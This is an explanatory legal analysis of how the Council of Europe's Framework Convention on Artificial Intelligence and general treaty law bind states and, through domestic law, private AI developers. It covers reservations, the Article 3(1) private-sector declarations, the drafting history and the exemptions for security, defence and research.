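# Opt-in clauses, reservations and declarations in AI treaties: who ends up bound

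## How treaties bind states and, through them, companies

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. States often join a treaty without accepting all of its obligations. A government may attach a statement that excludes a provision, decline an optional clause, or rely on an exemption in the text. A list of the states that have joined is therefore a poor guide to who has to do what under the treaty.

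This matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because governments have begun to write treaties on it, while companies do most of the leading work in the field. Frontier developers, the organisations that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are mostly private firms in the United States and China, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. A firm is "private" here if it is not a public authority and is not acting for one, even if its shares trade on a stock exchange.

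The main AI example is a Council of Europe treaty that aims to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its short name is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Framework Convention). The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of European states, separate from the European Union (EU). It opened the treaty for signature on 5 September 2024 to its own members, the EU and the non-European states that had helped to negotiate it. A framework convention sets out broad principles and leaves states wide discretion in how they carry them out. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces the choice of this form to a 2020 feasibility study, whose drafters thought detailed AI obligations premature, expected more states to accept looser ones, and worried that rigid rules would obstruct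 innovation.

### From signature to a binding treaty

The rules on joining treaties are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a short guide from the International Trade Centre, describes it as a codification of customary international law, meaning rules that bind states through general practice whether or not they have joined a treaty containing them. This has some practical importance because the United States has signed the convention but never ratified it.

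A state usually joins a treaty in two steps. First, its representative signs the agreed text. Then, after getting whatever approval its constitution requires, often a vote in parliament, the state ratifies the treaty by depositing a formal document with the body that keeps the treaty's records. Ratifying is how the state consents to be bound. A state that never signed can often join later by accession, which has the same legal effect. Under Article 12 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, signature alone is enough, without ratification, if the treaty provides for that or the negotiators agreed on it.

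A state that has signed but not ratified a treaty has few obligations under it. Article 18 requires the state to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose (what the treaty is for), and this duty ends once the state makes clear that it does not intend to join.

Ratification may not be enough either, because a treaty enters into force only when it meets its own conditions. The Framework Convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states, according to its explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024). On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty register, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories, including the United States, but only one ratification, which the EU made on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe,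 so the treaty still needed four more ratifications, at least three of them from members. The Vienna Convention defines a "party" as a state that has consented to be bound and for which the treaty is in force, so the Framework Convention had no parties in October 2026.

Once a treaty is in force, its parties must perform it in good faith (Article 26) and may not use their domestic law to justify a failure to do so (Article 27). Unless the treaty shows a different intention, it covers each party's entire territory and does not apply to events that ended before it took effect for that party.

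A state that does not join a treaty avoids nearly all of this. Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state (one that is not a party) without its consent. A third state can accept an obligation expressly in writing. A treaty rule can also bind third states by becoming customary law, but custom develops from what states do over time, and there is not yet much state practice on AI.

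### Taking less than the whole treaty

By default, a state consents to all of a treaty or none of it. Under Article 17(1) of the Vienna Convention, consent to part of a treaty is effective only if the treaty permits it or the other contracting states agree. Some treaties offer a choice between differing provisions, and Article 17(2) then makes a state's consent effective only if the state makes clear which provision it means. The chapter *Article 17* in Springer's commentary on the Vienna Convention describes the article as scarcely relevant in practice and close to superfluous. One likely reason is that a treaty that offers a choice can include its own rule for recording it. The Framework Convention, for example, requires each party to file a declaration on how it will deal with private actors.

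Article 2(1)(d) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a reservation as a unilateral statement, "however phrased or named", that a state makes when signing or joining a treaty and that purports to exclude or modify the legal effect of certain provisions for that state. A federal state might use one to limit its duties in fields that its constitution assigns to its provinces. A reservation made on signing lapses unless the state confirms it when ratifying. Reservations are also reciprocal. If one party reserves against an article on sharing safety test results and another accepts the reservation, neither owes the other its results, but the accepting party still owes its results to the remaining parties. Staying silent for twelve months counts as acceptance. Article 19 limits which reservations a state may make, chiefly by ruling out those that conflict with the treaty's object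 and purpose.

A declaration is a formal statement, made when a state signs or joins a treaty, that explains how the state reads the treaty or records a choice the treaty offers. Norway declared on signing the Framework Convention that it would apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors. A statement's legal effect cannot be judged from its label, and Overheid.nl lists reservations and declarations together in one column. Ukraine's entry includes a statement that the Framework Convention will not apply to its territory under Russian occupation. This narrows Ukraine's duties much as a reservation would, but it rests on a clause that lets each party specify the territory the treaty covers.

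The United Nations Convention against Torture (1984) illustrates three further devices. An opt-in clause binds a party only if it expressly accepts it. For example, the convention's expert committee may hear complaints from individuals only against states that have declared that they accept this. An opt-out clause binds every party except those that decline it. The same committee may open confidential inquiries into systematic torture in any party that did not refuse this when it signed or joined. An optional protocol is a separate treaty that parties to the main one may choose to join, and the torture convention has one under which international inspectors visit places of detention. Opt-in and opt-out clauses formally give states the same freedom, but a government that does nothing, as governments often do, is bound only by the opt-out clause.

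A scope exemption is a limit in the treaty itself that excludes an activity for every party, without any government having to file anything. The Framework Convention, for example, does not cover matters relating to national defence. Exemptions therefore appear only in the treaty's text and not in a treaty register.

### Why a company usually needs a domestic law

A company cannot ratify a treaty of this kind, and the treaty does not place duties on it directly. The company's duties come from implementing law, the domestic law by which a party turns a treaty duty into a duty on persons and companies. The Council of Europe explains that parties must bring their domestic law into line with their treaty obligations but may choose how. The EU has said in its declaration that it will apply the Framework Convention's principles to private actors through its AI Act, the EU regulation on AI. A firm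 that sells an AI system in the EU therefore answers to the AI Act and the authorities that enforce it. Stoyanova lists the drafters' decision to regulate private actors only indirectly among the changes that weakened protection during the negotiations.

In some countries a treaty becomes part of domestic law on ratification, and a court may apply a sufficiently precise provision without a further statute. This is unlikely to matter much for AI treaties like the Framework Convention, because a provision that each party shall adopt suitable measures requires the state to act but does not define what companies must do.

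Separate rules decide when a company's conduct counts as the state's own. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of jurists, set them out in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Its starting point is that private conduct is not, as such, attributable to the state. In theory, international law could make a state responsible for everyone linked to it by nationality or incorporation. The Commission explains that the law does not do this, partly to limit responsibility to conduct that engages the state as an organisation and partly to respect the autonomy of people acting on their own account.

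Article 4 attributes the conduct of a state's organs to the state, whether those organs are legislative, executive or judicial, central or local. A state cannot avoid responsibility for a body that in fact acts as one of its organs merely by denying it that status in domestic law. An AI laboratory inside a defence ministry would be an organ, but an ordinary company would not.

Article 5 extends the rule to bodies that are not state organs but that domestic law empowers to exercise governmental authority. The Commission's examples include private security firms that guard prisons and airlines with delegated powers over immigration control. The state answers only for the governmental part of such a body's work, so if a railway company has police powers, the state answers for its policing but not for its ticket sales. Similarly, if a statute empowered an AI developer to decide visa applications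 with its own system, the state would answer for those decisions but not for the developer's chatbot business.

Article 8 covers conduct on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, and the standard is high. In the *Nicaragua* case, the International Court of Justice held that the United States was not responsible for everything done by the contras, a rebel force it supported. Heavy subsidies and even general control did not suffice without effective control of the operations in which the violations occurred. An appeals chamber of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later preferred a looser test of "overall control" in the *Tadić* case, though the Commission notes that the chamber was dealing with individual criminal responsibility and the law of armed conflict. State ownership of a company is not enough by itself either. When a state-owned oil company seized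 property, a tribunal declined to attribute the seizure to the state because nobody had proved that the state used its ownership to direct it. Tribunals have attributed a company's conduct to the state where the state used its control of the company to bring about a particular result.

Under these rules, public money, a government contract or a state shareholding would not by itself turn a frontier developer into an arm of the state. An instruction from a security agency to carry out a specific cyber operation probably would, for that operation. Treaty drafters can adopt a broader rule. The Framework Convention's duties on public authorities extend to private actors acting on their behalf, and the Council of Europe reads this as including firms that work under a contract with a public authority.

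Attributing a company's conduct to a state makes the state responsible but gives the company no treaty duties. A state may also be responsible for the effects of private conduct that is not attributed to it, if it failed to take required measures. The International Law Commission gives the example of private individuals seizing an embassy. The host state is not responsible for the seizure as such, but it is responsible if it failed to protect the embassy or to regain control of it. Similarly, if a treaty obliged states to regulate AI developers, a state that failed to do so would be in breach because of its own inaction.

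### The four-link test

A treaty reaches a firm, on a given matter, only if four things are true:

1. A relevant state is a party to the treaty.
2. That state has accepted the provision on firms.
3. The treaty does not exempt the activity.
4. The state's implementing law imposes the duty on the firm.

A treaty may bind a company through the state where the company has its seat, trains its models or sells them, depending on how far the treaty and that state's domestic law extend.

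Suppose a treaty requires its parties to ensure that powerful AI models undergo safety testing before release. Its main text covers models that governments build, and an opt-in clause extends the duty to private developers. The treaty exempts research on models not yet available for use. The invented state of Kestria has ratified the treaty, which is in force, and has accepted the opt-in clause. Its parliament has passed a Model Testing Act with fines for developers that release untested models. Palimar, an invented private firm in Kestria, is about to put a new model on sale. All four links hold, so Palimar must test the model. That duty comes from the Act, which Kestria's regulator enforces.

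If Kestria had signed the treaty but never ratified it, it would owe the other states only the duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and Palimar would owe nothing because of the treaty. Kestria could still pass the Model Testing Act, and Palimar's obligations might then be the same as if Kestria had ratified, but Kestria could repeal the Act the next year without breaking any promise to other states.

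If Kestria instead ratifies the treaty but never accepts the opt-in clause, it is a full party and appears on every list of parties. Its ministries must test the models they build, but the treaty does not cover Palimar. This gap is the easiest to miss, because a reader who checks only whether Kestria has ratified will conclude that the treaty covers its companies.

If the clause is accepted again but Palimar keeps its trained model in the laboratory for staff experiments, the research exemption applies. The treaty then imposes no testing duty, however capable the model may be. Because the exemption covers the research activity rather than the company, Palimar comes back within the treaty when it releases the model.

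In the final case, the facts are the same as at the start, except that the Model Testing Act fails in parliament. Kestria is now in breach, and Article 27 of the Vienna Convention bars it from using the vote as an excuse. The other parties can hold Kestria to account, but they have no claim against Palimar, which may lawfully sell the untested model. Under a looser treaty, Kestria might not be in breach. The Council of Europe notes that a party to the Framework Convention may address private-sector risks through administrative or voluntary measures, without new legislation.

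A company that has no duties under one state's law may still have them under another's. If Palimar also sells its model in a neighbouring state that has ratified the treaty, accepted the clause and passed a law covering every model on its market, Palimar must test the model before selling it there, whatever Kestria has done. The EU's declaration takes the same approach, since it refers to private actors placing AI systems on the market in the EU and is not limited to European companies. Whether a developer is bound therefore has to be checked separately for each state where it does business.

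## The private-sector choice in the Council of Europe's AI convention

The second link of the four-link test is a state's acceptance of the provision on firms. In the Framework Convention, that provision is Article 3(1). Unlike the opt-in clause in the Kestria example, it gives every party some duty concerning private companies, and each party's declaration determines how detailed that duty is.

### The two points of Article 3(1)

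Article 3(1)(a) requires each party to apply the convention to the AI activities of public authorities and of private actors working on their behalf. The Council of Europe's explanatory report defines "public authority" broadly, covering every public-law body from municipalities to supranational organisations and any private person who exercises official powers. Stoyanova finds that these categories broadly follow the general rules on state responsibility, but expects disputes over what it means to act on an authority's behalf, because the meaning of public power is open to argument.

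One company can fall under both points. If a developer runs a chatbot for a tax office under contract and also sells it to the public, point (a) covers the contract work, and only point (b) is relevant to the public sales.

Point (b) covers all other private activity. Each party "shall address risks and impacts" arising from it in a manner that conforms with the treaty's object and purpose, which is to keep AI activities consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The party must declare whether it intends to do this by applying Chapters II to VI of the convention to private actors or by taking "other appropriate measures".

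Those chapters contain nearly all of the treaty's substance. Chapter II concerns human rights and democratic processes, and Chapter III sets out principles such as transparency, accountability, equality and privacy. Chapter IV requires remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated. Chapter V requires a framework for managing risks, including, where appropriate, testing before first use. Chapter VI adds general rules on matters such as discrimination, children and public consultation.

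Suppose a private bank uses an AI system to turn down loan applications. A state that applies the chapters to private actors must have measures that give rejected applicants enough information to contest the decision and a competent authority to complain to, so far as its existing international obligations require remedies. A state that has chosen other measures must address the risk that the system discriminates, but the treaty does not specify how. The state could rely on its equality law, guidance from the banking regulator, or the industry's own code.

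The treaty sets some limits on this freedom. According to the explanatory report, a party must adopt or maintain legislative, administrative or other measures, and merely acknowledging the risks is not enough. A party also may not use point (b) to limit its existing international obligations on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A state that is a party to the European Convention on Human Rights therefore keeps all its obligations under that convention, including any duty to protect people from private companies.

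A state can file its declaration when it signs or ratifies, and may amend it at any time in the same way. Article 3(1) requires no notice period and no consent from the other parties. It also does not restrict the direction of the change, so a party that has promised to apply the chapters to companies could switch to other measures by writing to the Council of Europe's Secretary General, who passes declarations on to the other parties.

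Commentators label this arrangement in opposite ways. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, calls it an opt-in, because the treaty's provisions cover private companies only where a state decides that they should. *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us*, a post on the political science blog The Loop, treats the choice of other measures as an opt-out. Neither label fits well. Opt-in and opt-out clauses determine what happens when a government makes no declaration, whereas Article 3(1) requires every party to make one and has no rule for those that don't. A party that ratified without declaring would breach that obligation. It would still have to address private-sector risks, but nothing in the text would apply Chapters II to VI to its companies. The effect is close to an opt-in for the detailed rules, but no party can opt out of the general duty to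 address private-sector risks.

### How the drafts changed

The Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which negotiated the treaty, began with a text that covered companies fully. The Council of Europe's *Zero Draft* (2022), proposed by the committee's chair on 30 June, committed parties to apply the convention "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". It set additional requirements for the public sector, such as a legal basis for each system. But for any system posing significant risks, states would have had to make providers and users, which the draft defined to include private companies, take preventive measures.

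Stoyanova describes the draft's approach as direct regulation of private actors. This slightly overstates it, because the draft placed its duties on states, which would have had to impose them on private actors through domestic law. Unlike the final treaty, the draft would have given states no choice about doing so.

The chair's next version, the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft* of 6 January 2023, still named public and private actors in its clause on scope but separated their obligations. One chapter concerned public authorities, and another covered AI used to provide goods and services in essential areas such as health, housing, employment and finance. Under the second chapter, each party had to ensure that AI systems complied with domestic and international law "insofar as" that law already required public and private actors to respect human rights. The new duty on private services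 therefore depended heavily on existing law.

Those words were gone by July. The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) applied to the design, development, use and decommissioning of AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, without specifying who carried out these activities. It also dropped the definitions of providers and users, and an asterisk marked the scope article as a proposal the committee had not yet discussed. Stoyanova treats this draft as the point at which direct regulation of private actors ended, but its wording is more ambiguous, because a clause covering AI systems with no limit on who runs them would ordinarily cover companies too. The July text seems to have left the dispute open.

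The dispute was still open on 18 December 2023, when the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) set out three options:

- Option A kept the neutral wording of July.
- Option B applied the convention to public authorities and entities acting for them. For private entities, each party would take "appropriate steps for the realisation of this Convention".
- Option C kept the neutral scope but added separate clauses on implementation. Parties would take all appropriate measures, including legislation, for public authorities. For private entities they would "take steps to address progressively" the risks and impacts.

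The final text, which the committee settled in March 2024, separates public and private activity as Option B did and takes from Option C the idea of addressing risks and impacts. It drops the word "progressively", so the duty applies in full from the day the treaty binds the party. Option C would have required parties to act in accordance with the convention's requirements, but the final text requires only conformity with the convention's object and purpose. None of the three options mentioned a declaration.

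### Who wanted the change

The declaration appears to come from an American proposal. Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (June 2023) quoted a text the United States had presented at a committee meeting in Strasbourg the week before. Under that text, the convention would cover AI systems used by or on behalf of a party, and any party "may" declare how far the convention would apply beyond that. According to Euractiv, the United Kingdom, Canada and Israel supported limiting the treaty to public bodies, and the EU opposed this.

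The final clause differs from that proposal in that each party must declare its choice, and a party that does not apply the chapters to companies still has a duty concerning them. Hoxtell, whose study for the Global Public Policy Institute relies on interviews about the negotiations, credits the European Commission with the requirement to declare. The Commission had wanted an opt-out, under which the treaty would cover private companies unless a state exempted them. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* describes the opt-out as an offer made to meet American concerns, so it may already have been a compromise on full coverage.

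Hoxtell attributes the American position mainly to domestic law. Congress had not passed a general AI statute, and the Biden administration's executive order on AI applied largely to federal agencies, so US negotiators could accept obligations on government use but not on private companies. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom backed the US position. The EU could easily accept full coverage of companies, because its AI Act was going to regulate them anyway, and for the same reason it could easily make concessions. Hoxtell reports that the Commission and many EU governments, including Germany and France, cared more about attracting many signatories than about a demanding text.

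The two sides met in January 2024 and failed to agree. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), a law firm's client note, reports that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign a treaty that extended its obligations to private companies. Of these, only the United Kingdom is a member of the Council of Europe. The others took part as observers without a vote, and their influence came from the possibility that they would stay out of the treaty.

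Companies themselves seem to have done little of the arguing. Meta, Microsoft and IBM took part in the process, but Hoxtell found that industry representatives largely limited their input once they saw that the treaty would not put new direct obligations on them. Their attendance at plenary meetings fell considerably after the July 2023 draft.

This account relies on leaks, press reports and interviews because the official record of state positions remains confidential. Stoyanova asked the committee's secretariat for the record and learned on 1 April 2025 that the preparatory works, including states' positions, are not open to the public. This is normal for the Council of Europe, which in the 1960s rejected a proposal to publish the negotiating papers of its conventions. The committee also moved the drafting into closed meetings, which Euractiv attributes to an American request, and its chair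 publicly rebuked those who had disclosed delegations' positions.

The civil liberties group Statewatch published one leaked set of official papers, the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft* (2022), which collects written reactions from September of that year. Switzerland wanted the treaty to reflect the different responsibilities of public and private actors, with specific requirements for governments where appropriate. Japan found the scope article "unclear and too broad", but did not say that companies were the reason. The Council of Europe's own anti-racism commission complained that the stricter rules applied only to the public sector. Statewatch's accompanying article, *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the British comments, unlike those of several other delegations, did not call for the treaty to cover the private sector.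 The same article wrongly states that the zero draft proposed rules only for public-sector systems.

There is little doubt that the United States sought the change. The accounts agree on this, though they differ slightly on which countries supported Washington, and the leaked wording of the American proposal resembles the clause that the committee adopted. It is less clear how other governments regarded the change, or what each understood by "other appropriate measures" when it accepted the phrase.

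### Three declarations and eighteen blanks

By 23 October 2026 Overheid.nl had recorded three declarations under Article 3(1).

| | Norway | Ukraine | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 5 September 2024, on signing | 15 May 2025, on signing | 15 May 2026, on ratifying |
| Choice | Apply Chapters II to VI | Take other appropriate measures | Apply Chapters II to VI through the AI Act |
| Private activity named | Activities of private actors | Activities of private entities outside point (a) | Activities of private actors placing on the market, making available and using AI systems in the EU |
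| Law named | None | None | The AI Act, with other EU law in support |

Norway's statement is a single sentence that follows the treaty's wording. Ukraine's also stays close to the text and does not specify what the other measures will be. Only the EU's declaration names a law, so a company could use it to work out which rules to read. A company in Norway or Ukraine would have to look in domestic law or wait for the government to explain how it plans to carry out its promise.

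The other 18 signatories had filed no declaration on this choice. They are Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Canada, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Japan, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, San Marino, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, the United States and Uruguay. None is in default, because a signatory may wait until ratification to make its declaration, as the EU did. The 18 include all five governments that, according to Akin Gump, had threatened not to sign. The United States has neither ratified the treaty nor said which course it would take.

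None of the three declarations has legal effect until the treaty is in force. The Council of Europe explains that the treaty enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period, which starts once the treaty has the five ratifications it needs. If the four missing ratifications had all arrived on 23 October 2026, the treaty would have entered into force on 1 February 2027. Some websites wrongly state that it entered into force in November 2025, six months before the first ratification.

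### Is the EU's declaration a reservation?

The EU's declaration describes private activity more specifically than the treaty does, and the difference could matter. The treaty's duty concerns activities "within the lifecycle" of AI systems. The explanatory report gives examples from planning and data collection through development and testing to supply, operation and retirement. The EU's declaration lists placing AI systems on the market, making them available and using them, all "in the European Union". It does not mention design, data collection or development.

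The phrase may refer to the companies, in which case a firm that sells an AI system in the EU is covered for the system's whole lifecycle, including the model's training. Or it may refer to the activities, in which case only selling and using the system are covered. The grammar favours the broader reading, because the words describe the private actors. But the EU also says it will apply the chapters "through the implementation of" the AI Act, so in practice the coverage depends on what that law requires of developers.

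Some private activity falls outside the EU's wording on either reading. A company in Lisbon might build a surveillance system and sell it only to customers outside the EU. It places nothing on the EU market, and it may never use the product itself. The treaty's research exemption does not apply, because it covers systems not yet available for use and customers already have this one. Since a treaty normally covers a party's whole territory, the company's work in Lisbon falls within point (b) but not within the activities the EU has named. A contractor that labels training data for other firms is in a similar position.

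To that extent the EU's wording is narrower than the treaty's, but the gap is smaller than the phrases suggest. This is because the treaty itself exempts much of the work done before release, and because, according to the explanatory report, a system that reaches users should in principle also comply in its design and development.

A narrower statement could amount to a reservation, whatever it is called. If the EU meant that it has no obligations regarding the Lisbon exporter, it would be excluding part of the legal effect of point (b) for itself. The Framework Convention does not permit this, since the only reservation it allows is one for federal states.

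The EU's declaration probably does not reduce its duty to address risks and impacts from private activity. It opens by recalling that duty in full, does not claim to reduce it, and makes a choice that the treaty requires of every party. The declaration adds that other EU law "may also apply", which leaves room for data protection or equality law to deal with companies that the AI Act does not reach. This wording commits the EU to little, but it is consistent with an intention to meet the whole duty. The EU's decision on signing the treaty, which Stoyanova quotes, likewise describes implementation through the AI Act and other relevant EU law.

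On this view, the EU remains responsible under point (b) for the Lisbon exporter and would have to show what measures address the risks of the exporter's work. If another party complained, the EU could not answer that its declaration had excluded such firms, but it could answer that its other laws were an appropriate response. Overheid.nl records no objection to any of the three declarations, but the convention has no parties yet, so governments have had little reason to examine them closely.

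The EU made a second declaration on the same day, applying the convention wherever the EU treaties apply, but only "with regard to the competence of the Union". None of the 27 EU member states appears in the register as a signatory in its own right. The EU's ratification therefore does not cover matters that member states have kept for themselves.

### The case against the choice

The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) gives its opinion on a draft treaty before the Committee of Ministers adopts it. PACE welcomed the draft AI convention but criticised its weaker coverage of companies than of public authorities, and urged states to apply it fully to companies. According to its opinion, PACE had argued for covering private actors since 2020. *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), describes PACE's concern as a potentially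 significant loophole in enforcement.

During the negotiations, a civil society coalition used ARTICLE 19's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* to demand that the convention cover the public and private sectors equally. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based group that monitors automated decision-making, warned while the negotiators were meeting that the options under discussion would keep private companies largely out of scope. After the text was final, Karine Caunes of CAIDP said it did not fully reach the AI systems with the greatest impact, which in her view are those in the private sector.

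The case for treating private companies like public authorities is strong on the facts. Private companies make many of the decisions about jobs, credit and information that affect people's rights. Under point (a), the chapters apply automatically to a town council that screens housing applications with AI. They apply to a large private landlord using the same software only if the state has chosen to extend them to private companies, although a person who loses a flat suffers the same harm in either case.

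According to the explanatory report, the obligation in point (b) binds all parties, whichever course they declare. A party that did nothing about private-sector AI would be in breach, regardless of its declaration. Some of the criticism therefore goes too far, as when Hoxtell incorrectly writes at one point that the treaty "excludes" private-sector applications.

A government could argue that a voluntary code drawn up with industry meets its binding duty to address the risks, since the explanatory report accepts voluntary measures. Such a code might work, but no company would break the law by ignoring it, so the fourth link of the test would be missing. The report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, as its opening makes clear, and a party could argue that a purely voluntary response to a grave risk falls short of the treaty's object and purpose. But that argument would go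 against the report, which is the most obvious guide to what the negotiators meant.

The explanatory report also says that parties that do not apply the chapters to companies are expected to develop their approaches "over time" as their private-sector regulation evolves. The right to amend a declaration makes this easy. But the expectation has no deadline, and the treaty does not oblige a party to review its choice. A government could also use the right of amendment to move in the opposite direction after an election.

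Stoyanova replies to the critics that the two courses are hard to tell apart, since applying the chapters also leaves states wide discretion over means. The chapters mostly oblige a party to "adopt or maintain measures", and under the explanatory report administrative measures can satisfy that phrase wherever it occurs. If so, the critics overestimate both what Ukraine's choice gives up and what Norway's secures. Much of the weakness they attribute to the choice comes from general wording throughout the treaty.

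The two options still differ, because a state that applies the chapters must have measures for companies on a list of subjects, including information for affected people, a way to complain and the documentation of risks. Another party or a campaign group can go through that list and look for gaps. A state that takes other measures has accepted a single broad aim, and a failure to meet it is much harder to show.

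Supporters defended the compromise as a way to secure participation. The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty* raises the concern that the effort might collapse over the American request to exempt companies. The United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and the United Kingdom had threatened not to sign, but all five did. None had ratified by October 2026, and Hoxtell considers American ratification highly unlikely under the Trump administration. So far, the concession has brought signatures from these countries but no binding commitments. It could still become more valuable, because a state that ratifies later will at least have to declare a position on its companies and account for it.

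### Reporting and review

Article 24 requires each party to report within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done to give effect to points (a) and (b). Parties must report whether they apply the chapters or take other measures. This duty is probably the most useful check on the private-sector choice. Ukraine, for example, has named no measures in its declaration but will have to describe some in its report.

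The reports go to the Conference of the Parties, where all the parties have seats. Under Article 23 its tasks include identifying problems with the treaty and examining the effects of any reservation or declaration. It could therefore consider whether the EU's wording leaves a gap for exporters without first deciding whether the declaration is really a reservation. It could also compare how governments have used the phrase "other appropriate measures" and recommend how to interpret it. The parties may propose amendments, help settle disputes amicably and hold public hearings, where critics could raise particular cases.

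Article 23 does not let the conference reject a declaration, order a party to change course or impose a penalty. It also does not provide for individual complaints like those the torture convention's committee can hear. The Secretary General convenes the conference when necessary, which need not be every year, and must do so if a majority of the parties or the Committee of Ministers requests it.

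The format of the reports will depend on rules of procedure that the conference has yet to adopt. It must do so by consensus within twelve months of the treaty's entry into force. If only five parties have joined by then, any one of them could block a demanding format. Hoxtell expects the first parties to set the precedent for how much governments disclose, and notes that a high standard could deter others from ratifying. The EU has an interest in a detailed format, since it has already named the law it relies on and would have little trouble filling one in. If the treaty entered into force in 2027, the earliest parties would have until 2029 to submit their first reports.

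## Exemptions for research, national security, defence and federal states

Article 3(2) to (4) of the Framework Convention exempts certain activities concerning national security, research and national defence. These exemptions apply whatever a party has declared, so they are the same for Norway, Ukraine and the EU, which made different declarations about private companies. For a company, the third link of the four-link test depends on these paragraphs. The treaty also lets a federal state make one reservation, which limits its obligations for its constituent states or provinces.

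### National security

Under Article 3(2), a party "shall not be required to apply" the convention to AI activities related to the protection of its national security interests. A government may therefore apply the treaty's principles to its intelligence agencies, but it does not breach the treaty if it chooses not to.

The exemption in Article 3(2) depends on the purpose of the work and, according to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, applies whatever type of entity does it. If an intelligence service pays a private firm to sift intercepted messages with AI, the firm's work is exempt, just as the service's own would be. Without the exemption, the treaty would have covered the firm as a contractor of a public authority.

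Security activities must still comply with international law, including human rights obligations, and respect democratic institutions and processes. The Council of Europe explains that an activity interfering with human rights must have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact and, where the state's human rights treaties so require, be necessary and proportionate. These duties come from the state's existing obligations, so their content varies between parties. The consequence of a violation is also unclear. On one reading, unlawful surveillance loses the exemption and becomes subject to the convention. But the condition appears only as an "understanding", which seems a weak basis for so large a consequence.

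Many frontier models are dual-use, so the same model may summarise reports for an intelligence agency and answer questions from the public. Under the explanatory report, activities are exempt only "insofar" as they relate to national security, so the convention still covers a dual-use system's other intended uses. A developer cannot take a public chatbot outside the treaty by licensing the underlying model to an intelligence agency. The treaty also covers ordinary policing, even against threats to public security, as long as national security interests are not at stake. The report gives no test for distinguishing threats to public security from threats to national security, so a police force's use of AI to track suspected extremists could fall inside or outside the treaty.

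Few governments would have accepted a treaty that opened intelligence work to periodic reports and public hearings, and work exempted under Article 3(2) is still subject to human rights law. The exemption is nonetheless large, because surveillance is among the uses of AI most likely to interfere with privacy and political freedom. Its main weakness is that no independent body decides whether a government has claimed it properly. Article 26 requires each party to have independent bodies that oversee compliance with the treaty, but a government that invokes Article 3(2) can argue that it has no obligations for them to oversee. Another party could object, but Article 29 provides only for negotiation or other peaceful means that both sides choose.

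### National defence

Article 3(4) goes further. It excludes "matters relating to national defence" from the convention altogether, with no choice for the party and no human rights condition. The Council of Europe took the phrase from its 1949 founding Statute, which keeps defence outside the organisation's work. The Council adds that other international law still governs military AI.

The explanatory report's passage on dual-use systems covers only national security. The same approach should apply to defence, since selling a model to the public does not become a defence matter because an army also uses it. But the phrase "relating to" is broad, and a company whose research is partly funded by a defence ministry might argue that the whole project is a defence matter.

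The Council of Europe has no mandate over defence, so it could hardly have supervised armies through its AI convention. States usually negotiate military limits in arms control treaties, which have their own protections for secrets, such as restrictions on what chemical weapons inspectors may see. But Article 3(4), read literally, exempts an army's recruitment software as well as its weapons, even though people applying to join the army face much the same risk of discrimination as other job applicants. Article 22 lets each party grant wider protection than the treaty requires.

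### Research and development

Article 3(3) exempts research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing or similar activities could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Two provisions apply even to exempt research. Article 13 calls on parties to enable controlled environments where developers can test systems under official supervision. Article 25(2) requires parties to exchange relevant information, as appropriate, including on risks that arise in research and in the private sector. A government that learned of a dangerous result from a company's exempt research might therefore have to share it.

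The phrase about potential interference also appears at the start of Article 3, where it limits the scope of the whole convention. If it described activities in both places, the exemption would have no effect on testing, since harmless tests would already be outside the treaty and risky ones would always be inside. The explanatory report suggests another reading, because in several places it describes the AI system, rather than the activity, as having the potential to interfere. On that reading, a system capable of harm is within the treaty's general scope, and Article 3(3) exempts tests of it that the developer conducts safely. A regulator would then have to look at how the developer set up the test as well as how dangerous the model is.

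Researchers run many experiments on systems that nobody will ever use, and having to document and consult on each one would burden universities and companies for little gain. The research exemption also loses much of its effect once a system is released, because the system's design and development should in principle comply too. But a developer that keeps its strongest model in-house may never have to account for how it built it.

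### A frontier model from training to release

Suppose a private developer works in a state that is party to the treaty and has chosen to apply Chapters II to VI to companies. The developer trains a new frontier model, tests it, lets its staff use it and then releases it.

The treaty does not apply to the training, because training is research and development and the model is "not yet made available for use". This exemption has an exception for risky conduct, but it covers only "testing or similar activities", and training is hard to describe as either. The exemption holds even if the training data include private information about millions of people, although the Council of Europe expects exempt research to follow existing human rights law, domestic law and professional ethics. If the developer later releases the model, its choice of data should in principle comply with the treaty.

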